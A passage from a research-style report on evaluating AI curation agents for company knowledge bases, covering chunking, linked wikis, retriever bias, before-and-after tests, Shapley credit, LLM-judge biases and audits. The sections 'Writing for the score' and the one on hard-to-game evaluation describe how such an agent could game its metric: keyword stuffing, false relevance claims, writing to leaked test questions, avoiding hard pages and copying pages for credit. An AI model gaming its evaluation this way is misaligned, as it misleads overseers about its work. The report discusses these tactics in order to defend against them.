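| Fixed-length passages | 36.2 | 9.8 |
| Fixed-length passages, each with a note on its context | 39.1 | 11.4 |
| Passages cut at section boundaries | 40.3 | 11.7 |
| The same, with headings from other documents | 40.3 | 10.9 |
| The same, with the right headings | 41.3 | 12.5 |
| The same, but choosing sections before passages | 38.0 | 11.0 |

Splitting documents at section boundaries helped most, and adding the right headings gained about one more point. The wrong headings gave no benefit or did harm, so the gain came from the headings' meaning. The context notes written by a language model helped less than good boundaries did. They also take up space, so when the answering model could read only 512 tokens, passages with notes covered less of the relevant text than passages without them.

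A language model also inferred the sections and headings in this table from text without headings. Using the original headings instead added 1.3 points on Wikipedia and made no measurable difference on the papers.

All these gains are small, and Kuehlkamp and colleagues did not test whether they led to better answers. A reranker raised nearly every score by 4 to 6 points, at least as much as any change to the passages did. A company may therefore gain more from improving its search system than from rewriting its documents.

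*A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) found a much larger effect. It compared 36 ways of splitting text, using five embedding models. Groups of two paragraphs scored 0.459 out of 1, against 0.244 for fixed-length pieces. But the fixed-length pieces were only 100 characters long, about one sentence, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of paragraphs.

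*Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic pieces of 256 tokens. Paragraphs did 2% better than these pieces with the embedding model Jina v3 and slightly worse with another model, Nomic. The evidence closest to a company's own files comes from Nigeria LNG, a gas company. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (Taiwo and Yusoff, 2026) found that splitting the company's manuals and specifications by structure gave better retrieval overall than splitting them by meaning, and cost less. No method worked well on piping diagrams.

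Very small passages make retrieval worse. When Zhou and colleagues stored every fact separately, retrieval across a collection was 18–22% worse than when they stored paragraphs. A curation agent that splits pages into claims to check them shouldn't also use those claims as its search index.

Converting the whole document into numbers before cutting it into passages recovered much of that loss, because each passage's numbers then reflect the surrounding text. But it also made the right passage within a single book harder to find, by 4% to 53% on average depending on the model, so it may help staff find the right manual but not the right page in it. Overlapping neighbouring passages is another common precaution, but *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found no measurable benefit from it with SPLADE, a retriever that matches weighted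 words.

Evidence on context notes is mixed. Anthropic, which proposed them in 2024, reported 35–49% fewer failed searches in its own tests. *Reconstructing Context* (2025) found that notes combined with keyword search and a reranker raised Jina v3's score only from 0.303 to 0.317, on just 50 queries.

Software can also add metadata to each passage. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a short header with fields such as the company, section and year. For the Swiss meal allowance, the header could name the country and the date the rule took effect. In *A Systematic Framework for Enterprise Knowledge Retrieval* (2025), giving metadata a 10% weight consistently helped retrieval, but results got steadily worse as the weight increased.

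Another option is to have a language model write questions that each passage answers. *Doc2Query++* (2025) found that these questions helped embedding-based search when indexed separately, but added noise when mixed into the text. It also found that having questions cover all of a document's topics mattered more than the number of questions.

### Linked pages for agents that can browse

The LLM wiki design assumes a reader that can search and browse. In *Retrieval as Reasoning* (May 2026), researchers at WeChat describe *LLM-Wiki*, a system they built. Its agent can search page names, alternative names and tags, or open a directory and follow links from page to page.

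One test question was which of two films had the older director. Ordinary RAG found both film pages but gave the wrong answer. It missed the directors' biographies, which don't resemble the question. The wiki agent read the film pages, followed the links to the directors and compared their birth dates.

The table shows results on three sets of 500 questions that require combining facts. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the answers match the correct ones.

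| System | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 76.4 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Agent that searches unlinked passages | 77.8 | 66.9 | 84.4 |
| Wiki with a single search | 72.2 | 60.1 | 78.9 |
| Wiki without the Error Book | 80.1 | 69.9 | 87.7 |
| Full LLM-Wiki | 83.9 | 73.9 | 91.1 |

With only one search, the wiki did worse than ordinary RAG on the original passages, so a company whose assistant searches once per question could get worse answers by switching to a wiki.

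The benefit also depends on how many documents a question requires. On a set of questions about Chinese essays, LLM-Wiki scored 55.4% when the answer required four or more documents, compared with 35.0% for ordinary RAG. When one document was enough, it scored 76.0%, barely above keyword search at 75.4% and below a rival system at 78.3%. The researchers explain that the compiled pages sometimes omit small details. Most questions about the VPN guide need only one document, so the example firm would gain more on questions such as "Which policies change if we close the Zurich office?"

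The Error Book turns recorded errors into rules for later drafts. For example, if the model linked to a page that didn't exist, the new rule is to link only to pages in the index. The system rechecks the faulty page from time to time and closes the entry once the error is gone. The Error Book accounts for 3.4 to 4.0 points of the full score.

Broken links and badly formatted references made up 58–84% of the recorded errors, depending on the collection, and unsupported facts made up 6–13%. These figures cover only the errors that the checks caught. Code can find nearly every broken link, but the language model that checks facts may miss an invented fact.

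Answering a question took about as long as with ordinary RAG, but building the wiki took more computation. For each source passage, the system must choose the relevant pages and then write the updates. If each step takes one model call and the example firm's documents have ten passages each, the firm would need 200,000 calls before anyone could ask a question. Page selection may also get worse at tens of thousands of pages, according to the paper.

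### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

Earlier studies found that retrievers often rank text written by a language model above human-written text with the same meaning. If that were generally true, a curation agent could raise a page's ranking by rewriting it, without improving it.

The finding has held up only in part. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that contain both human passages and machine-written versions of them. Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on examples that people had labelled as relevant to a search. All five favoured the machine-written text on every collection, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

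The other eight retrievers had no common bias. Among general-purpose embedding models, GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 collections, while BCE favoured human-written text on 12.

Huang and colleagues then trained three of the retrievers that had no consistent preference on labelled search data, and all three shifted towards machine-written text. This is probably because passages labelled as relevant tend to have more predictable wording, as machine-written passages do, so a retriever can learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. But a passage's predictability correlated only weakly with its score (at most 0.033), so other features of the text probably matter too.

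These tests cover retrievers, not language models that rerank results, and many of the retrievers are several years old. A company can easily test its own system by having the agent rephrase 100 pages without changing any facts, putting both versions in a test index, and counting how often the new version ranks higher. If the count is far from 50, a rise in the rankings is poor evidence that the agent's rewrites are better.

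### Writing for the score

Suppose the example firm rewards its agent whenever a page it edited appears in the top five results of a test search. The agent could add "remote access, login, can't connect, working from abroad" to the end of the VPN guide. This tactic is called keyword stuffing, which *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes as adding more words from the query to a page.

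The agent could also add a claim about the guide's relevance, such as "This is the complete official answer to all questions about remote work." A retriever compares wording and can't check whether the claim is true, so the guide may appear for questions about home-office furniture and take the place of a page that answers them.

Website owners and online sellers already try to get AI search engines to cite their text, and research on their methods gives some idea of what works. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested common rewriting methods with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the search engines' language models. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area brought a significant improvement, none of them in question answering. Gains also shrank as more authors used the methods, because they were competing for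 the same places.

Automated trial and error works better than hand-written rewriting recipes. *E-GEO* (2025) tested both on 13,746 product queries matched with Amazon listings. Ten of its 15 hand-written recipes had no effect or made things worse, the survey reports. A program that repeatedly improved its own rewriting instructions beat all 15 by a wide margin, and its strategy worked on five different AI search engines. A curation agent that can edit a page, see its new rank and try again could use the same method, so the firm can't rely on the failure of simple tricks for protection.

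Unlike a seller, the firm doesn't benefit when one page outranks another. It should therefore decide in advance which passage answers each test question, and credit the agent only when the system retrieves that passage. It should also deduct points when an edited page displaces a correct result, and reject any edit made for retrieval that changes the page's claims.

### One text or two?

People and retrieval systems mostly benefit from the same things, which is the best argument for giving them one text. Clear sections, accurate headings and named subjects help both, and people can spot errors in what the assistant reads because they read it too. The drawback is that some additions, such as lists of likely questions, help retrieval but get in people's way.

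A company can avoid that by keeping the page written for people as the original and generating a machine-readable layer from it, with context notes, metadata and questions. The company can then add whatever helps retrieval without lengthening the page, and can delete and rebuild the layer at any time. However, document owners usually approve only the page they see, so an error in the layer may go unnoticed.

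Pages written mainly for agents make the most sense where agents do most of the reading. Agents don't lose interest when pages repeat information, and the LLM-Wiki results suggest that linked pages help with questions that span several documents. Context files, which coding agents read to learn how a software project works, are an early example. But few people read these pages, so errors may go unnoticed.

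For the example firm, the evidence favours one well-structured text with a small generated layer. A wiki would be worth testing for questions that span many documents, but only if the assistant can follow links.

Any second layer can drift from the original. If the facts in the VPN guide change four times a year and its owner corrects the page immediately, a layer rebuilt once a month will be out of date for about eight weeks a year. During those weeks, staff who open the guide see the new server address, while staff who ask the assistant may get the old one.

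The firm should therefore rebuild the layer whenever someone saves the page. It can also store a hash of the original passage with each generated entry, so the retriever can skip any entry whose source has changed. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the layer directly. Otherwise it could respond to a complaint about a wrong answer by fixing the assistant's copy and leaving the error on the page that people read.

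## How can one measure whether a knowledge base helps the work done with it?

A page can be accurate, current and easy to retrieve without helping anyone finish a task. The most direct way to test whether curation helps is to have an assistant answer the same questions before and after it.

### The same questions, before and after

Suppose the example firm collects 500 questions with known answers and saves a copy of its knowledge base. The assistant answers every question from the saved copy. The curation agent then does its work, and the assistant answers them again from the new version. The retriever, the language model and the marking stay the same, so the firm doesn't mistake a better model for better documents. The agent must not see the questions, or it could write pages to fit them.

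The assistant gets 350 answers right before curation and 368 after, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. Comparing the two results for each question shows how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 328 | 22 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 110 |

McNemar's test uses only the 62 questions whose result changed. If curation made no difference, about half of them should have improved and half got worse. With b gains and c losses, the statistic is

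(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 22)² / (40 + 22) = 324/62 ≈ 5.2

This gives a p-value of about 0.02, so an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance in about one test in 50. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 0.5 to 6.7 points. The formula becomes unreliable when few answers change. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test of workplace assistants, uses an exact calculation when fewer than 25 results differ.

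Using the same questions before and after curation makes the test much more sensitive. If the firm had used a different 500 questions after curation, the same two scores would give a p-value of about 0.2.

A test with human readers needs a slightly different design, because people do a task faster the second time. The firm can give half of its volunteers the old pages for the first ten tasks and the new pages for the next ten, and reverse the order for the other half. It should record how long they take as well as whether they succeed.

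### Reading the 22 losses

Someone should read all 22 losses, because the average gives each the same weight. If the assistant now tells a contractor to connect without approval, or gives an engineer a wrong recovery step, that one loss may outweigh the 40 gains. Reading the losses also helps the firm find the agent's mistakes, such as a merge that dropped an exception.

Some losses may be marking errors. Suppose five of the 22 answers marked as losses give the new meal allowance, but the answer key still has the old one. With a corrected key, those five losses become gains, and the net gain rises from 18 questions to 28. The firm has to check the 40 gains just as carefully, since correcting mistakes only among the losses would make the agent look better than it is.

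Other losses are due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed 7,554 runs from a public test in which AI agents did the same tasks with and without written guidance. The average score was lower with guidance in 169 of the 1,421 pairings of a task with an agent set-up, but chance would have produced about 328 lower scores if guidance had no effect. No task showed a statistically significant loss, though with at most three runs per condition, the test could easily have missed real harm.

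The firm can therefore rerun all 62 changed questions several times with both versions of the knowledge base. If a question is answered correctly in nearly every run with the old version and incorrectly in nearly every run with the new one, that suggests a real loss.

A higher total score is not enough to show improvement if the old page was simply restored wherever the score fell. Zhang and Long tested a similar shortcut, a rule that used an agent's score without guidance to decide whether to load the guidance. The rule seemed to add 2–3 points, but it seemed to add 4–7 points when they shuffled the labels to remove any real effect of the guidance. On fresh runs, it produced no significant gain. A company that uses one set of runs to choose between page versions needs another set to measure the result.

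### What the model knew already

The firm should also run the 500 questions without any documents. If the assistant gets 120 right, the knowledge base added 230 right answers before curation, and the agent's work added 18 more.

The 120 questions show little about whether the documents help. An assistant may answer that the VPN uses port 443 because that is the usual port for secure web traffic, regardless of what the guide says. The questions can still show harm. If the assistant answers one correctly without the documents and incorrectly with them, an outdated page may have led it away from the correct answer, as happened in Ahmed and colleagues' tests.

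Citations are poor evidence that a knowledge base helped, because a model can answer from memory and still cite a retrieved passage. *Cited but Unused* (2026) compared methods for telling whether an answer came from the passage or from memory, using a scale on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Methods that work on whole passages, such as removing one and checking what changes, scored only 0.59 to 0.67. Comparing the model's word probabilities at the exact word in question, with and without the documents, scored 0.79.

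### Retrieval failure, missing document or wrong document?

The assistant still gets 132 questions wrong. Better documents can fix only some of these errors, so a reviewer needs to diagnose each one. The reviewer starts from the known answer and looks for a page that states it.

| What the reviewer finds | Fault | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No page covers the question | Missing document | Ask someone who knows to write it |
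| Pages cover it, but only with a wrong answer | Wrong document | Correct the page |
| A page has the right answer, but the retriever didn't return it | Retrieval failure | Fix the search, or the page's headings and wording |
| The retriever returned the right passage, and the model still answered wrongly | Reading failure or conflicting passages | Look for a contradictory page, then test another model |

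Giving the model only the right passage helps diagnose the last two faults. If it then answers correctly, the cause was the search or the other passages it received. If it still fails, either the passage is unclear or the model can't use it.

Readers can seldom detect the fault from an answer's wording. Miao and colleagues at China Mobile built 983 test cases from 491 real questions in workplace logs in China, using three kinds of imperfect search results, and gave the cases to 13 language models.

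In 227 cases, the passages were on the right topic but lacked the information needed, so the model should have declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, declining only 42.7% of the time, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined 6.6% of the time. When a document is missing, an assistant will therefore usually answer confidently anyway, so a company can't find the gaps in its knowledge base by counting how often its assistant says "I don't know".

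In 309 cases, the passages contradicted each other. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the contradiction most often, at 44.3%, and GPT-4.1 least often, at 18.5%. All 13 models did better on cases whose instructions said how to handle conflicts, but only two of the models showed a significant difference in how often they declined. The researchers did not assign the instructions at random, so other differences between the cases may explain part of these results.

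The other 447 cases mixed useful passages with irrelevant ones, and each question came with several requirements, for example on format and citations. The best model met 83.8% of the individual requirements, but only 26.8% of its answers met all of them. A test that passes only answers meeting every requirement can therefore fail most answers even when the knowledge base is good. The firm should grade the facts separately from the format, or an improvement in the documents may not raise the score.

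The models date from 2025, and newer ones will probably do better. Miao and colleagues also used a language model for much of the marking, though its marks matched those of human experts in 88% of a sample.

### Do context files help coding agents?

Software developers have run some of the most careful tests of whether documents help AI agents. They tested context files, which are project guides for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. Makers of coding agents recommend these files, and over 60,000 public projects have one.

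*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 established tasks and 138 new ones. The agents worked with no context file, with one written by a language model or, on the new tasks only, with one written by the project's developers. Compared with no file, model-written files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones.

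The machine-written files increased the cost of running the agents by 20% on the established tasks and 23% on the new ones. The agents did act on what the files said. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which cost money without solving more tasks. Most developer-written files included a project overview, but agents with a context file were no quicker to reach the code they needed to change.

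*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with 288 runs on up to 17 tasks. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent's code passed all the tests.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No context file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole file in its prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| A wiki to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are no larger than chance would produce. Khatri estimates that any true effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but the experiment had too few tasks to firmly rule out a larger one. He calculates that it would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

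Khatri also examined runs in which the code had failed only a few tests. The agents had mostly chosen a poor design or made a subtle programming error, and no fact in the context file would have prevented these mistakes.

These trials suggest that documents can look good without improving the work. Khatri rated one of the three context files "Excellent" and the other two "Good" on his own checklist, yet they didn't help the agents complete more tasks. An agent can write tidy overviews for all 10,000 of the example firm's documents and score well with an LLM judge, while the firm pays more per answer and gets no more answers right. The firm should therefore record cost and time in every before-and-after test.

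### Facts that a model cannot infer

The trials don't show whether documents help when they contain facts that exist nowhere else. A coding agent can usually work out a project's layout by reading the code, but an assistant can't deduce that the Swiss meal allowance is €60. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each task as a detailed specification, which may have supplied information that would otherwise have come from the documentation.

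One result from Khatri suggests the same thing. One project's file had a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per task. With the file in its prompt, it ran the suite 2.44 times and finished about 24% sooner. This result is tentative because Khatri noticed it only after the main analysis, in five tasks from one project.

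A larger trial found a clear benefit from a different kind of document. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents packages of expert guidance for 87 specialised tasks, such as scientific calculations and security analysis. The guidance raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and software. When three of the agents wrote their own guidance first, their pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no guidance. The gain from expert guidance may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers rejected proposed tasks on which it made no measurable difference.

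Zhang and Long reanalyzed runs from this benchmark and found three tasks in which the guidance contained a requirement missing from the task description. One task was to calculate the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate, and the grader accepted only answers within 0.01 km of its own. Zhang and Long tried three methods, and the only one that passed used a map projection named in the guidance but not in the task. Average scores on the three tasks rose from 5.0% to 79.6% with the guidance, and leaving these tasks out reduces the average gain across all comparisons from 18.7 points to 16.1.

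A requirement that appears only in the guidance is a defect in a benchmark, because it partly reveals how the grader works. In a company, though, supplying such facts is one of the main reasons to have documents, because many correct answers depend on a past choice that nobody could deduce.

Wrong documents also change what agents do. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports on 40 projects whose instruction file specified one convention while the existing code used another. By default, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file. The proposed fix is to add one sentence giving the code precedence. Bad context files are therefore worth correcting even if a study finds that good ones have no measurable effect.

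### Which document deserves the credit?

A before-and-after test measures the effect of the whole knowledge base. The firm may also want to know how much each page contributes, so that it can decide which pages to keep or correct. The simplest method, leave-one-out, is to remove one page and measure how far the test score falls.

This method fails when the knowledge base contains duplicates. Suppose a contractor asks how to connect from abroad, and the assistant needs both the VPN guide and the contractor rules to answer. If there are two identical copies of the guide, removing either one changes nothing because the other remains, so both get zero credit. An agent that archived every document with no credit would remove both copies, and the assistant could no longer answer the question.

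The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids this. It adds the documents one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when it arrives. If v(S) is the score with a set of documents S, and n is the total number of documents, the value of document i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

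where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The three documents in the example can arrive in six orders. The contractor rules complete the answer in four of them, copy A in one and copy B in one.

| Document | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| VPN guide, copy A | 0 | 1/6 |
| VPN guide, copy B | 0 | 1/6 |
| Contractor rules | 1 | 2/3 |

The Shapley values add up to the one right answer, and identical documents get equal credit. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) notes that only Shapley's rule has both properties and meets the rest of his standard conditions.

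However, a positive Shapley value doesn't mean that the firm needs the document. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this for two identical AI models, each of which gets half the credit although either could do the job alone. Splitting credit this way would also let a curation agent cheat. If an employee's page is the only one that answers a question, it gets a credit of 1. If the agent then copies the page, the original and the copy each get 1/2, so the agent gets half the credit without adding any information.

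Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Ten retrieved passages can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, and the model has to answer from each. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) limits the work to about ten sets per passage. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random parts of the text and estimates each part's effect from the results. It did well with only 32 trials. The table shows the computation needed for the firm's 500 questions.

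| Method | Model runs per question | Model runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 5,500 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 16,000 |
| Approximate Shapley values | 100 | 50,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 512,000 |

*MaxShapley* (2025) describes a method designed for search engines that write answers. The method used less than 6% of the tokens that exact calculation needs, and the sources it identified as important closely matched those that people identified.

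The methods that need less computation also have trouble with duplicates. According to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, its approximation assumes that documents are independent, which is unrealistic because passages retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that ContextCite splits the credit for a repeated fact among its copies, so every copy can look unimportant.

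Document credit is most useful to a curation agent for finding harmful pages. If removing last year's expenses policy turns six wrong answers into right ones, the agent has good evidence that the page misleads the assistant. Credit is much less suitable for choosing what to archive because, like page views, it would be zero for a data-centre recovery procedure in a year without a major failure.

### Where do the test questions come from?

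The result of a before-and-after test depends heavily on the questions, and every convenient source has a bias.

| Source | Includes too many | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Problems that staff couldn't solve alone | Questions that the documents already answer well |
| Assistant and search logs | Routine questions | Rare emergencies, and questions that people have stopped asking |
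| Questions a language model writes from a page | Questions that one page answers in its own words | Facts that no page contains |
| Tests built from changed documents | Recent changes | Old errors that nobody has touched |

A test made only from support tickets will understate how useful the documents are, and it can miss damage to pages that already answer people's questions. The solution recorded in each ticket can serve as the answer key. But a solution from March may contain a VPN address that has since changed, so each answer needs an expiry date.

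Logs contain people's questions in their own words, but few examples of some important failures. Miao and colleagues' logs contained only 12 natural cases of missing information and 27 of contradictions. They constructed another 215 cases of missing information and 282 of contradictions. On average, the 13 models recognised 36% of the natural contradictions and 32% of the constructed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Constructed cases therefore seem a reasonable substitute, although 27 natural contradictions are too few to be sure.

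A language model can easily generate test questions, but it tends to reuse the wording of the page it has just read, which makes retrieval too easy. If it reads only the new version, the test will also favour that version, because no question will cover an exception that the agent deleted. The firm should generate questions from both the old and new pages, then have people who have read neither version rephrase them.

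Filtering the questions can add another bias. *One Fact, Many Places* examined a filter that keeps a question only when hiding one part of a page clearly affects the answer. The filter kept 68% of the questions about facts stated once and 37% of those about repeated facts. A firm that used such a filter would lose many of the questions that could show whether merging duplicates had helped.

A fixed test also goes out of date along with the documents. *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents* (Saxena, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep a test current. The team tried it at Microsoft, which was moving services to a new computing platform. Developers write a short document for each kind of change that a service needs. Software then searches the code of services that developers have already moved for edits that match each document. An AI agent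 gets the code from before those edits, and its own edits count as correct if they match the developers'. When a requirement changes, the developers edit the document and generate the test again.

A comparison using 137 documents and four services found that everything in the generated tests also appeared in tests that developers had made by hand, but the generated tests included only 25% to 67% of the handmade content. An early version of the handmade tests mistakenly included obsolete files.

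A test like this has a weakness when it is used to evaluate the documents themselves, because an error in a document can carry over into the test. If a curation agent wrongly changes the meal allowance and the firm then generates its answer key from the edited policy, answers that give the wrong amount will count as correct. The key has to come from a system of record or from people's confirmed work.

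A test built from logged questions also needs separately written questions about emergencies, because the log can easily miss them. If a major failure happens once in two years on average, a three-month log has only about a 12% chance of covering one. Even if it does, a random sample of 500 from 20,000 logged questions has only a 2.5% chance of including any particular question. The log may also be empty for the most important hours, because a failure that shuts down the data centre can shut down the assistant too.

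The firm can write perhaps 30 questions from its incident scenarios and drills, such as "The servers won't restart after a power cut. What do I do first?" It should report their results separately. If it adds them to the other 500 and the agent's changes cause three of the 30 to be answered wrongly, the overall score falls by less than 0.6 percentage points, and improved answers to a few questions about canteen menus would hide the drop.

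## What makes an evaluation of a curation agent hard to game?

A curation agent writes the documents that the test measures, so it can raise its score by writing for the test. If it can guess the questions, it can insert short answers to them. If an LLM judge grades its edits, it can learn which formatting the judge scores highly. It can also avoid pages where it would probably make mistakes, such as the data-centre recovery procedure, and edit easier ones instead.

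Selection can have the same effect without any attempt to cheat. Suppose the example firm tries 20 equally good versions of the agent's instructions, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The top-scoring version will look about 3 points better than it is. Similarly, if one version produces headings that the judge scores highly, the firm will keep it. Hiding the test from the agent prevents deliberate gaming, but the firm can detect the effect of selection only by using fresh data.

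### Held-out questions

Held-out questions are test questions that the agent never sees and that nobody uses to tune it. Once the firm has used a question to choose between versions of the agent, that question is no longer held out, so the final measurement needs a separate set.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), the researchers tuned an LLM judge's prompt on 540 examples. As a precaution, they then froze the prompt and labelled 108 new examples. They warn that the results on the first 540 may be too optimistic.

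Questions can also leak into the documents. If the test assistant's searches appear in the log that the agent reads to find gaps, the agent may write a page for every failed test question. An employee may paste some of the questions into a page about the assistant. The firm should keep test searches out of the log and search the knowledge base for the questions' wording before each test. It can also include a few questions with no true answer, such as one about the opening hours of a canteen that doesn't exist. If a page with those hours appears, the questions have leaked.

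Replacing test questions over time limits the damage from leakage and selection and helps to measure it. Suppose a firm has 250 old questions and writes 250 new ones after a year. Using last year's saved copy of the knowledge base, an assistant answers 70% of each set correctly, which suggests that the sets are equally hard. Using the current version, it answers 84% of the old questions and 75% of the new ones correctly. Most of the 14-point gain on the old questions therefore probably comes from leakage or selection. The margin of error on the 9-point gap between the sets is about 7 points, so a much smaller test could not reliably detect it.

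### An evaluator separate from the agent

An agent that grades its own work can repeat its mistakes in the grades. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that score their own past experiences and reuse the ones that look most useful. These agents reinforce the experiences they have most overrated. The paper concludes that a useful verifier must be reliable, and its errors must not follow the agent's original bias.

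If the agent writes 100 false claims, a judge that misses 20% of errors independently of the agent will pass about 20 of them, while a judge with the same blind spots as the agent could pass all 100. A second copy of the agent's model therefore offers little protection, especially if it reads the same outdated sources. The judge should use a different model where possible and get its evidence directly from systems of record, and the agent should have no access to the judge's files.

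### What sways an LLM judge?

Even an independent judge may reward the wrong things. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, so an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. In one set, only one answer in each pair used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. In another, one answer in each pair was about 2.8 times as long as the other. The table shows how often each judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus how often it preferred the other.

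| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make text easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

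The newer *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in 2026, and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no preference for length in this test but a strong one in Soumik's, so the difference probably comes from the method. Norman and colleagues used existing answers that differed in many ways, whereas Soumik padded one answer without adding content. Soumik's test is closer to the case of an agent that pads pages.

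Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be consistent and still biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B each gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, but they chose the answer in one position about 63% and 69% of the time, respectively, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Repeating a judgement is therefore a poor check on whether it is right.

Some AI judges favour their own output. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too highly even after the researchers controlled for length, while Llama 3 8B rated its own too low. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a bias in which a judge rates identical text differently if it is labelled a revised or improved version, which matters particularly for edits. The firm should therefore remove the agent's change notes and show the judge the old and new pages in random order.

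LLM judges can also miss substantive changes. In *ReFACT* (2025), GPT-4o picked the true version of a scientific text over an altered one only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Models were especially poor at locating errors where one name or term had replaced another. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added more and more factual errors to answers and found that LLM judges tracked the errors less reliably than some other automated methods.

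LLM judges do better on some tasks. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four judges largely agreed on 250 answers, and one judge's grades correlated well with people's opinions (0.82). But most disagreements came from leniency or superficial keyword matching, and an agent could exploit both.

High agreement with people can also mislead. If 90% of edits are good, a judge that approves every edit agrees with people 90% of the time without detecting a single bad one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

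κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here raw agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 90%, so κ is zero. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded κ by 34 to 41 percentage points on a widely used test, though part of that gap is probably because the raw figure leaves out ties.

Before using a judge, the firm can test it on pairs of edits to the same pages. One edit in each pair improves the formatting but makes a correct number wrong, while the other leaves the formatting plain and the number right. A judge that rates the first edit higher isn't suitable for grading the agent.

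### Random audits by people

An audit of randomly chosen pages makes it harder for the agent to hide bad work or avoid difficult pages. The sample must include pages that the agent left alone, because a sample of its edits would show only the work it chose to do.

Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, distinguish an audit, which takes a sample to judge how well a process is working, from an inspection, which tries to find every error. A firm with 10,000 documents seldom has the resources for an inspection.

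Even an audit needs a large sample to detect rare harm. If 1% of the agent's edits are harmful, the firm must check about 300 random edits to have a 95% chance of including at least one. At ten minutes each and €50 an hour, that costs €2,500. If the rate is 0.1%, the firm must check about 3,000 edits, which costs €25,000.

Reviewers also miss errors. In Aurigemma and Panko's experiment, students checked other students' spreadsheets and found 54 of 97 errors, or 56%. If the firm's reviewers did no better, they would need to check about 530 edits instead of 300, which would cost €4,400. Trained staff checking familiar documents might do better, but not if they rush.

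Fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as LLM judges in earlier research cited by *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). A target for the number of errors found can also distort an audit. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) warns that such targets may tempt software inspectors to find just enough defects to pass. The firm should therefore pay reviewers for their time and have a second reviewer recheck part of the sample.

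### Planting errors on purpose

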